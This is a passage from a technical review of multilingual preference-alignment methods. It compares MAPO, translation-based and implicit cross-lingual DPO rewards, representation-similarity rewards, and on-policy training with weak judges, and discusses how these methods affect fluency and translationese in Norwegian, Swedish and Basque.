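MAPO beat imitation every time, although imitation requires knowing the right answers and MAPO's score doesn't. The gains were larger on MSVAMP, which had no matching training set, than on MGSM. On MGSM, though, MathOctopus 7B fell from 52.0% to 45.6% in English and from 43.2% to 40.8% in French. The preference pairs contained no English, but English accuracy rose on MSVAMP, so the loss in English isn't general.

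### When the English answer is wrong

Before training, MathOctopus 7B solved only about half the English problems in these tests, and its English solutions to the training problems were probably often wrong too. The method works even though a Swahili solution that repeats an English mistake can outscore a correct one.

A likely reason is that right answers match each other more often than wrong ones do. Suppose the model is right in English 50% of the time and in Swahili 40% of the time, and that two wrong solutions reach the same number one time in ten. If the errors are independent, both solutions are right in 20% of cases (0.5 × 0.4) and share a wrong answer in 3% (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1). So 87% of the Swahili solutions that match the English one are correct, compared with 40% of all Swahili solutions. In practice the benefit will be smaller, because the same model wrote both solutions and the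 errors won't be independent.

The quality of the English reference still matters. *CM-Align* (2025) also ranks answers by their consistency with an English one. On mathematics problems, an English reference picked at random was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% for one picked by a vote among several English answers. The references picked by vote also produced more accurate preference pairs.

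Outside mathematics, agreement with an English answer is weaker evidence of quality. If someone asks in German which number to call in an emergency, a good answer is 112. An English answer to the same question might well give 911, and a reward for matching it would favour a German answer that also gives 911. A vote among the English answers wouldn't help if most of them assumed the user was in America.

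A translator's probability can also favour literal wording. A German sentence that follows the English word for word makes the English easier to predict than an idiomatic sentence with the same meaning. Zhang et al. suspected that judge models prefer text that is predictable from English. The score used by She et al. instead measures how predictable the English is from the other language, and the model is trained to raise that score. This probably does little harm in mathematics, where only the final number counts towards the test score. For ordinary chatbot answers, it could directly teach the model to write translationese, but the experiments measured accuracy, not style.

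### Choosing the translation over the direct answer

In *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-Improving*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024) dropped the scoring step. They assumed that the model's English answer is better than its answer in another language, and remains better after translation.

In one experiment, Google Translate put 1,000 English prompts into Spanish, Russian, German and French. Llama 3 8B Instruct answered every version, then translated its English answers into the other four languages and its other answers into English. For a German prompt, for example, the chosen answer was the translation from English, and the rejected one was the answer Llama wrote directly in German. For an English prompt, the chosen answer was the one Llama wrote directly in English, and the rejected one was a translation from another language.

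The non-English pairs are thus the reverse of Cohere's. Cohere's reward model at least scored both answers, while in Yang and colleagues' data the rule alone decides the label, so the translation wins every German pair. In the terms of the first section, the difference in reward is

r(chosen) − r(rejected) = q(translation) + b − q(direct answer)

and a large positive b fits all the German labels perfectly, whatever the answers contain. The English pairs push b the other way, but they are only a fifth of the data, and a model can easily learn one habit for English and another for German.

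Yang and colleagues trained on these pairs with DPO and a second loss, the average of −log P over the tokens of the chosen answer, which makes the model imitate that answer. For German, the model therefore learns to imitate translations and to prefer them to answers it wrote directly.

### Whether the translation is really better

Yang and colleagues checked their assumption by having GPT-4 score answers to 100 prompts from 0 to 10. They also had it compare 100 pairs in each language.

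| | Spanish | French | Italian | German | Russian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of direct answers | 8.34 | 6.43 | 6.66 | 4.69 | 2.21 | 0.76 |
| Score of translated English answers | 9.32 | 9.17 | 8.72 | 8.96 | 7.75 | 7.89 |
| Pairs in which the translation won | 57% | 60% | 57% | 70% | 74% | 79% |

The translated answers scored lower than the English originals, which had scored 9.60, but still higher than the direct answers in every language. In English, the direct answer won 72% of pairs against a translation from another language. The ranking therefore holds after translation on average, but it is much less reliable for individual pairs. In Spanish and Italian, the label was wrong in 43% of pairs, and with only 100 pairs, getting 57% right could easily be chance.

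The scores in Russian and Japanese are very low because Llama 3 often answered prompts in these languages in English, and GPT-4's instructions required an answer in the language of the prompt. A translation into Japanese therefore beat an English reply because of its language, not the quality of its advice. After one round of training, Llama replied in the wrong language less often, and the translation's advantage in Japanese dropped sharply.

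### How much the pairs added

GPT-4 compared the models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on X-AlpacaEval, a translated set of 805 prompts. The table gives the win rates in percent. For the middle row, Yang and colleagues trained Llama only to imitate translations of its own English answers, without any rejected answers.

| Training | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
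| None | 24.90 | 18.08 | 7.81 | 8.65 | 14.18 |
| Imitation of translated answers | 21.88 | 18.98 | 15.90 | 16.68 | 18.15 |
| Two rounds of preference pairs | 34.09 | 21.21 | 19.25 | 16.02 | 20.34 |

Averaged over the four languages other than English, the preference pairs raised the win rate by 7.0 points and imitation alone raised it by 5.2, so most of the gain seems to come from learning to produce the content of the English answers in the right language. The pairs have the clearest advantage in English, where imitation lowered the win rate and the pairs raised it by 9.2 points. In those pairs the translation is the rejected answer, as in Cohere's design.

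The method does more than correct replies in the wrong language. It also raised the average of Qwen2 7B, which seldom makes that mistake, from 13.9% to 18.6% across the four languages.

Part of the improvement came from longer answers. The team later published win rates for the same Llama models that use a regression to control for judges' preference for longer answers. On that measure, the Spanish win rate fell from 17.52% to 15.91% after two rounds. Spanish is also one of the languages where the translation was initially hardly better than the direct answer.

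The method helped less in languages that Llama wrote very badly. With GPT-4o as the judge, two rounds raised the win rate in Swahili from 1.01% to 2.07% and in Bengali from 1.05% to 4.49%, though Thai rose from 2.79% to 28.07%. Translating the answers with Google Translate instead of Llama brought Swahili to 3.45% and Bengali to 5.99%. A better translator evidently helps, but not enough to make up for a base model that is very weak in the language.

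Yang and colleagues also compared their method with MAPO on mathematics, using the same amount of training data for both. Across the five training languages, Llama's accuracy rose from 51.5% to 63.2% with their pairs and to 61.3% with MAPO. Their method had an additional advantage because they used known answers to keep only the problems that Llama had solved correctly in English.

They acknowledge that translations by language models may contain artifacts, but argue that these translations are fluent and that a test translated by another system wouldn't reward the same habits. Both points are reasonable, but neither measures how the trained models write. Cohere's pairs and these should push a model's wording in opposite directions, yet both teams reported higher win rates. The most likely explanation is that differences in content and in the language of the reply affected the judges' verdicts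 more than translated wording did.

### The reward inside an English DPO model

The same five researchers then tried a more precise signal. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* takes the implicit reward of a model trained with DPO in English and applies it to answers in other languages.

The formula for this reward comes from the RLHF objective. The policy π tries to earn a high reward r while paying a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the reference model π_ref. For a prompt x and an answer y, the policy that balances the two best is

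π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The first term is the implicit reward.

Suppose β is 0.1, and English preference training raised the log-probability of answer A from −120 to −100 and that of answer B from −90 to −85. A's implicit reward is 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 and B's is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. A ranks higher even though B is still more probable, because the reward measures how much preference training raised an answer's log-probability, not how probable the answer is.

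Unlike MAPO's reward, the implicit reward has no built-in preference for closeness to English. If literal wording makes a German answer a thousand times more probable under both models, that factor cancels in the ratio. The implicit reward could still acquire such a preference if the English training changed how the model treats German wording, and the training pairs would not correct it because they contained no German.

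### Three ways to score a German answer

The team used Llama 3 8B after DPO training on UltraFeedback as the trained model, and the same Llama before DPO as the reference. They translated 3,000 UltraFeedback prompts with Google Translate and sampled ten answers to each from the model in the prompt's language, so none of the answers were translations. The best and worst of the ten became a preference pair.

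They compared three ways of calculating the implicit reward of a German answer:

- The cross-lingual reward combines the English prompt with the German answer. The English prompt begins with an instruction to answer only in German.
- The direct multilingual reward combines the German prompt with the German answer. This is the zero-shot transfer that Wu and colleagues and Hong and colleagues tested with ordinary reward models.
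- The translate-to-English reward combines the English prompt with an English translation of the German answer, which Llama produces itself.

All three subtract a length penalty, which the team adjusted separately for each language. The table shows win rates on X-AlpacaEval after one round of training. The first figure in each cell is the length-controlled win rate, and the second is the ordinary win rate.

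| Language | Before training | Cross-lingual | Direct multilingual | Translate-to-English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17.24 / 17.35 | 20.46 / 26.40 | 19.87 / 26.86 | 18.37 / 24.95 |
| Spanish | 11.32 / 12.41 | 14.52 / 19.49 | 12.59 / 17.79 | 8.69 / 12.56 |
| Russian | 11.05 / 13.82 | 16.00 / 22.50 | 11.54 / 18.86 | 7.44 / 12.01 |
| German | 10.17 / 11.87 | 14.54 / 19.69 | 10.12 / 17.33 | 6.09 / 10.33 |
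| French | 11.56 / 13.09 | 17.08 / 21.20 | 15.67 / 20.58 | 7.11 / 12.63 |
| Average without English | 11.0 / 12.8 | 15.5 / 20.7 | 12.5 / 18.6 | 7.3 / 11.9 |

The cross-lingual reward did best in all four languages other than English. Since it scores the same German answers as the direct multilingual reward, the improvement must come from changing the prompt. Developers whose prompts were originally in English can make this change easily.

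Translating answers before scoring them lowered the length-controlled win rate in every language except English, by between 2.6 and 4.5 points. The ordinary win rate fell by less than 2 points in Russian, German and French and rose very slightly in Spanish. The models' answers also became 30% longer on average without getting better, which accounts for much of the drop in the length-controlled win rate.

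GPT-4o checked the preference labels on 100 pairs per language. Across the four languages, it agreed with the cross-lingual reward on 65% of pairs, with the direct multilingual reward on 56%, and with the translate-to-English reward on 47%, which is no better than guessing. A separate 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes reached 62%.

After a second round of training with the cross-lingual reward, the average length-controlled win rate across the five languages was 18.24%, up from 12.27% before training. The ordinary win rate rose more, from 13.71% to 26.43%. In a separate run on low-resource languages, two rounds raised the length-controlled win rate from 10.29% to 23.19% in Thai and from 2.95% to 7.85% in Bengali, but only from 2.61% to 3.21% in Swahili.

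### Why translating the answers may have hurt

The team hypothesizes that translation distorts an answer's meaning and context, so the reward model scores something other than what the user would read. They didn't test this separately, and the experiment allows several other explanations.

One risk, which Okapi's ranking shared, is that the translator repaired the answers. A Russian answer full of wrong case endings can become flawless English. Two answers of very different quality may then earn almost the same reward, with small, arbitrary differences in translation determining which becomes the chosen answer. The translator was an 8-billion-parameter model working from languages it wrote poorly. A better translator might have introduced fewer errors but would probably have made more repairs.

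The translate-to-English reward also can't detect a reply in the wrong language. If Llama answers a German prompt in English, translation into English leaves the reply unchanged, and it may score higher because it contains no translation errors. The cross-lingual reward compares the answer with an instruction to use only German, but the translate-to-English reward used the English prompt without that instruction. Training on it could therefore have encouraged English replies, which the judge on X-AlpacaEval marks down. The team doesn't report how often each trained model replied in English.

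The team could separate these explanations fairly easily by discarding replies in the wrong language before scoring, then comparing Llama's translations with those of a much stronger translator. If the losses disappeared after the first step, distorted meaning wouldn't be the main problem.

The result is also limited to implicit rewards. These depend on the exact probability of every token, so unusual phrasing in a translation might affect them more than it would affect the scores of a judge model prompted to assess content. Okapi's ranking by ChatGPT, which also used English translations, may therefore have been more accurate than these figures suggest.

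### Similarity to English inside the model

A later experiment makes the wrong-language explanation more plausible. *LaCoMSA* (Tran, O’Sullivan and Nguyen, 2026) used the same Llama model and the same 3,000 prompts, but without a translator or an implicit reward. It relied on earlier findings that a model's middle layers represent a text's meaning in much the same way whatever its language.

The basic reward, s, is the average cosine similarity between the middle-layer representation of a German answer and those of ten English answers to the same prompt. Like the translate-to-English reward, it cannot penalize an answer for being in English.

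After one round of training with this reward, the length-controlled win rate was 25.40% in English but had fallen to 10.63% in Spanish, 6.99% in Russian, 8.32% in German and 10.65% in French. After the second round, the rates in those four languages were between 1% and 2%, and the model had learned to switch to English.

To prevent this, Tran and colleagues added a check at the last layer, where representations differ more by language. They calculate how similar the answer is to typical German text, subtract its similarity to typical English text, and call the difference φ. The reward then becomes

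reward = s · σ(0.5 · (φ − s))

where σ is the logistic function. Suppose a German answer has s = 0.70 and φ = 0.3. Its reward is 0.70 × σ(−0.2) = 0.315. An English reply with s = 0.80 and φ = −0.3 gets 0.80 × σ(−0.55) = 0.293 and loses. But if the English reply had s = 0.95, it would get 0.331 and win. The check is a discount and not a ban, so it works only while English replies don't have too large a lead in similarity.

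With the check, the model averaged about 17.5% over the four languages after two rounds, almost exactly what it averaged with the cross-lingual reward. Tran and colleagues report a slightly larger advantage for their method over all five languages, 19.08% to 18.24%, but the five results in their table average 18.52%.

Other recent work has also needed a separate reward for using the right language. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) trained a model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese, rewarding similarity of meaning. Without the language reward, the model often mixed the two languages in its output. Adding a reward for using the same tokens as the reference translation made the results worse, presumably because a good translation can use different words. This counts against rewarding literal closeness even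 in translation, where it would seem most justified. *Think Natively* (2025) rewards a model for reasoning in other languages along the same lines as in English, and separately for staying in the user's language.

A language check doesn't remove the dependence on English content. A German answer that gives 112 as the emergency number can pass the check and still score lower than one that gives 911, if the English answers all give 911. *MPO* doesn't compare the wording of answers across languages, so a Swahili answer doesn't have to resemble the English one. It matches only the gap in reward between a safe answer and an unsafe one. If the gap is 3 in English and 1 in Swahili, training pushes the Swahili gap towards 3. However, the method needs labelled pairs in Swahili.

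## A Norwegian test of training on translated answers

The experiments so far mostly measured accuracy or win rates, and both can rise while a model's writing still sounds foreign. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model stays more fluent if it never imitates a translated answer. They asked native speakers which of three models wrote the most fluent Norwegian. Their alternative to imitation was on-policy training, in which the model learns only from answers it has just generated, as Cohere's RLOO models did.

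### Three models with a common ancestor

All three models descend from Mistral Nemo 12B, an open multilingual model. Researchers had already trained it further on Norwegian text to produce NorMistral 11B, which writes good Norwegian but hasn't learned to follow instructions. Samuel and colleagues first trained NorMistral for one pass on LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen English prompts and answers, to teach it the format of a conversation. They kept this stage short to preserve the model's Norwegian.

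They then trained two copies of the resulting model on No Robots, a dataset of about 10,000 prompts with English answers written by people. They translated the dataset with Tower-Plus-72B, which they considered the best open translation model for Norwegian.

- The translated model imitated the translated answers, in three passes through the data.
- The on-policy model saw only the translated prompts. It wrote eight answers of its own to each, and a judge model scored every answer from 1 to 10.

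The third model was the official instruction-tuned version of Mistral Nemo, whose developers haven't described the instruction tuning. It also served as the judge. Samuel and colleagues deliberately chose a judge with poor Norwegian so that nobody could attribute the on-policy model's fluency to the judge.

The judge read the prompt, the model's answer and the English answer from No Robots, then wrote its evaluation in English. Its instructions covered correctness, style, safety, reasoning and length. An English reply to a Norwegian prompt could get at most 2 points. The judge had to consider whether the text was easy to read, but not whether it sounded like a native speaker's.

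### What the native speakers preferred

Five master's students, all native speakers, compared the models' answers to 100 prompts that other native speakers had written. Three models gave three pairs per prompt, or 300 in all. The students had instructions to ignore accuracy, completeness and length, and could rate a pair as equally fluent. Each student worked 15 to 20 hours at 236 kroner an hour, so their wages totaled at most about 23,600 kroner.

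The model that more students preferred got one point for the pair, and a tie gave each model half a point. The table shows each model's percentage of the points.

| | Against on-policy | Against translated | Against Mistral Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy model | – | 67.5 | 91.8 |
| Translated model | 32.5 | – | 87.5 |
| Mistral Nemo | 8.2 | 12.5 | – |

About a third of the pairs between the on-policy and translated models were ties, so a score of 67.5% means the on-policy model won about 51 of the 100 pairs and lost about 16, a gap too large to be chance. Samuel and colleagues compare 79.7% with 60.0% in their conclusion, but those averages include each model's easy wins over Mistral Nemo.

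The on-policy model won often, but usually not by much. Samuel and colleagues describe both models as very fluent and attribute most of the difference to occasional translationese. After one pass of training on translations, the model asked to describe Eurovision began with *Basert på opprinnelsen* ("based on the origin"), an opening more typical of English. In a longer run, the answer after the third pass sounded natural, but after the fourth the model wrote *på en natt i mai* ("on a night in May"), where Norwegian needs no preposition.

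Ordinary users might notice less than the students did. The students' guidelines included a list of typical translated phrases, such as *gjøre en forskjell* ("make a difference"), and an instruction to let even small differences count. The students also saw the two answers side by side. This may explain why they could tell the models apart, although people in earlier studies had trouble recognizing translated text.

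### How a judge with poor Norwegian can train a fluent model

Training a model to imitate a translated answer raises the probability of every token in that answer. If the answer contains *på en natt i mai*, the phrase becomes more likely, however odd it sounds.

In on-policy training, the judge contributes only a number. If r is the judge's score for one of the eight answers, training gives that answer the weight

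A = (r − mean of the eight scores) / (standard deviation of the eight scores)

Suppose the scores average 6, with a standard deviation of 1.25. An answer that scored 8 gets a weight of +1.6, so training makes it more likely. An answer that scored 5 gets a weight of −0.8, so training makes it less likely. Mistral Nemo makes mistakes in Norwegian, such as *deres intime og personlige tonen* (literally "their intimate and personal the-tone"), but the policy wrote both answers, and none of Mistral Nemo's Norwegian enters the training data.

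The judge can still influence the wording through its choices, so a judge that favours translated text could push the policy towards translationese. A policy that rarely writes translationese gives such a judge little of it to reward, but the risk would be greater for a policy that often mixes natural and translated phrasing.

### Eight judges compared

For further tests, Samuel and colleagues replaced the students with an automatic fluency scorer. They trained it like a reward model, on pairs in which one text was more fluent than the other. Some pairs contained a language learner's sentence and its correction, and others a Norwegian sentence and its back-translation. Where the students had agreed on a preference, the scorer picked the same answer 85.5% of the time. It gave the on-policy model 92.2 out of 100 and the translated model 85.7. A scorer trained to rate back-translations lower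 could exaggerate that gap, but the students had also found a difference between the models.

Samuel and colleagues then repeated the on-policy training with seven other judges. The writing score in the table is each judge's own win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Norwegian rewriting and summarizing tasks, with Llama 3.3 70B picking the winner.

| Judge | Judge's writing score | Judge's fluency | Fluency of the trained policy |
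|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 29.7 | 67.0 | 92.2 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 70.4 | 83.4 | 94.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 20.2 | 70.9 | 92.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0 | 62.8 | 92.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.7 | 84.2 | 93.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 43.5 | 39.0 | 93.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 59.9 | 43.2 | 93.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 75.2 | 50.7 | 92.9 |

The judge's fluency made almost no difference to the trained policy's score, with a correlation of 0.07. Qwen 2.5 14B wrote the worst Norwegian of the eight judges, yet the policy trained with it as judge scored 93.1, well above the model trained on translated answers.

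Samuel and colleagues also see no clear relation between the policy's fluency and the judge's other abilities. But in the table, the judge's writing score and the policy's fluency have a correlation of 0.77. With only eight judges this could be chance, and the best and worst policies are only 2.1 points apart. Still, a judge that is better at writing tasks may give slightly better guidance.

All eight judges handled Norwegian well, scoring between 86% and 92% on a reading test. The experiment therefore doesn't cover judges that handle the language very poorly, like the reward models that did little better than chance at scoring answers in Bodo and Santali.

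### A thousand translated answers

Even a small amount of translated text lowered fluency. Samuel and colleagues translated LIMA into Norwegian, used it in place of the English version for the short first stage, and then ran on-policy training as before. The final fluency score was 91.0, compared with 94.2 with the English version. On-policy training didn't restore the lost fluency, probably because it can only select from answers the policy already writes, and the judge wasn't checking for translationese.

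More English training also lowered fluency, to 93.2 after two passes through LIMA and 92.8 after four. Samuel and colleagues report a single figure for each setting, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain. It seems sensible to avoid translated answers where possible, but training on a thousand of them did much less harm than training on all of No Robots in translation.

Longer on-policy training did no visible harm. In a run with Mistral Large as the judge, fluency stayed around 93 after the first 50 steps. It had started at 87.5, mainly because the model still answered some prompts in English after the LIMA stage. Training the model to imitate translations also taught it to answer in Norwegian, but its fluency ended below 87.5.

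The choice of translator mattered more than the choice of judge. Samuel and colleagues translated the No Robots dataset with five systems and trained a model to imitate each version.

| Translator | Parameters | Fluency of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Tower-Plus | 72.7 billion | 85.7 |
| MADLAD-400 | 10.7 billion | 82.4 |
| NLLB | 3.3 billion | 75.5 |
| Seed-X | 7.5 billion | 73.4 |
| OPUS | 0.1 billion | 68.2 |

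The English answers and the training method were the same each time, so this is good evidence that the model copies the translator's wording. The OPUS result may be somewhat too low, because the fluency scorer was trained on back-translations by systems in the same family. Today's best general models may translate better than Tower-Plus and narrow the gap further, but Samuel and colleagues didn't test any.

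### Fluency is not usefulness

The students judged only the language, so their preference doesn't show that the on-policy model gave better answers. Samuel and colleagues chart both methods' scores on rewriting and summarizing tasks during training, but discuss only the fluency curves. They say that Mistral Nemo is a poor reward model compared with larger ones, and that the choice of judge seems to affect qualities other than fluency. So a developer would still want a strong judge.

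Their sample answers about Eurovision suggest that on-policy training also improved content. After 25 steps the answers were in Norwegian but not always very helpful, and they improved until about step 75. But at step 100 the model wrote that the contest has one semi-final, when it has two. The model trained on translated answers got this right after its third pass. One question can't show which model is more accurate, but it shows that an answer can sound more natural and still be less accurate.

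On-policy training also takes more computation than imitation. Each step used 128 prompts with eight answers each, so the judge had to write 1,024 evaluations per step. Imitation needs no judge, and the developer translates the answers only once.

### What the comparison mixes together

The two Norwegian models differ in training method as well as exposure to translated answers. Imitating answers written by Norwegians might also have made the model less fluent than on-policy training did, if the writers' style differed from what the model had learned. Samuel and colleagues had no such answers, which is one reason they chose Norwegian. They could have trained another copy to imitate the on-policy model's highest-scoring answers, using the same method as the model trained on translations but without any translated answers.

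They also did not compare translated preference pairs with original ones. In DPO on translated pairs, the rejected answers are translations too, so it could affect fluency quite differently from imitation. The result applies more directly to the imitation stage that often comes before preference training, as in Okapi.

The on-policy method also used translated prompts, and its judge compared each answer with an English one, so it could reward American assumptions. The translated prompts might affect the answers' wording too. Kunz and colleagues found that smaller models preferred translated-sounding Swedish more often when the prompt included the English source sentence. A Norwegian prompt with English phrasing could have a similar, weaker effect, but the on-policy model did well on the students' test, where the prompts were originally written in Norwegian.

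### A similar loss in Swedish

*Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly — and Forgotten Quickly* (Kunz, 2026) measured the effect of translated instructions and answers on Swedish models. The main test used sentence pairs from a book about English influence on Swedish. For "let us take a look", the literal translation is *Låt oss ta en titt*, while the book recommends *Kom så kollar vi* (roughly "come and we'll check"). A model passes a pair if it gives the idiomatic sentence the higher average probability per token.

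The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training on the translated data. Random guessing would score 50%. The small model has 135 million parameters.

| Test | 8-billion-parameter Llama | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Idiomatic or translated wording | 82.08 → 59.70 | 69.40 → 50.00 |
| Correct or altered idiom | 94.14 → 88.91 | 81.79 → 68.41 |
| Correct or wrong word | 90.17 → 87.45 | 85.58 → 80.58 |
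| Other learner errors, such as grammar and spelling | 94.69 → 94.10 | 92.65 → 92.35 |

The Llama preferred the idiomatic sentence in 110 of 134 pairs before training and in 80 afterwards. Its grammar hardly changed, so a developer who tested only for correct Swedish would have missed most of the loss. The small model's translations came from a Gemma model that Kunz had told to write natural, idiomatic Swedish. The 20 conversations checked contained little obvious translationese, but the small model still lost its preference for idiomatic wording.

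Kunz followed the small models throughout this training and found that the drop came early, but even a tenth of the dataset's 456,780 conversations is about 46,000. Samuel and colleagues' test with LIMA used only a thousand translated answers, so it is better evidence about brief exposure. Kunz evaluated the Llama only before and after training, so its results don't show how fast the loss occurred.

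The Swedish experiment also lacked a model trained on instructions originally written in Swedish. Kunz notes that many of the idiomatic sentences are closer to speech than to formal writing. Instruction training of any kind might lower a model's score by making it more formal.

Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of translation, though in English and at an earlier stage of training. Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, trained small models from scratch on either original English or English translated from one of 24 languages. None of the models trained on translations predicted original English as well as the model trained on originals. On grammar, the best of them, trained on translations from Swedish, scored 74.37%, close to the 75.44% of the model trained on originals. The texts differed in content as well as origin, but the training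 method was the same, so it can't explain the gap.

### Basque, where translated answers did no visible harm

Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger human test in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* and found no such loss. Over two weeks, about 1,680 Basque speakers compared answers from many models and gave 12,890 preferences, rating content and language separately.

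Sainz and colleagues had trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Basque text, the first with English instructions and answers, the second with Basque translations of them, and the third with both. The copies scored 1036, 1034 and 1038 for language, on a scale where the original Llama scored 783. The differences among the three copies are well within the margin of error. The copy trained on translations scored slightly higher for content than the one trained on English instructions (1045 against 1031), though that could also be chance.

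The most likely reason for the difference from the Norwegian results is that the Basque models' training continued to include original Basque text. Kunz suggests mixing in original text as a possible remedy but didn't test it. Alternatively, Llama's Basque may have been too weak for subtle translationese to matter, because its other mistakes were more obvious. *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages* (2024) also tested Basque models trained on translated instructions, including No Robots, but its single native judge assessed how well the models followed 100 instructions, not fluency by itself.

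Norwegian has only about 5 million speakers, but it already had a model that wrote the language well, and on-policy training preserved that fluency. In 2025, by contrast, Sainz and colleagues knew of no open model family that could write correct Basque. If all eight of a model's answers are clumsy, a judge can only choose the least clumsy. For a language like Basque, a developer first needs enough original text to teach the model to write. In the Basque experiment, adding that text raised the models' overall scores by more than 300 points when they had no other Basque training data.
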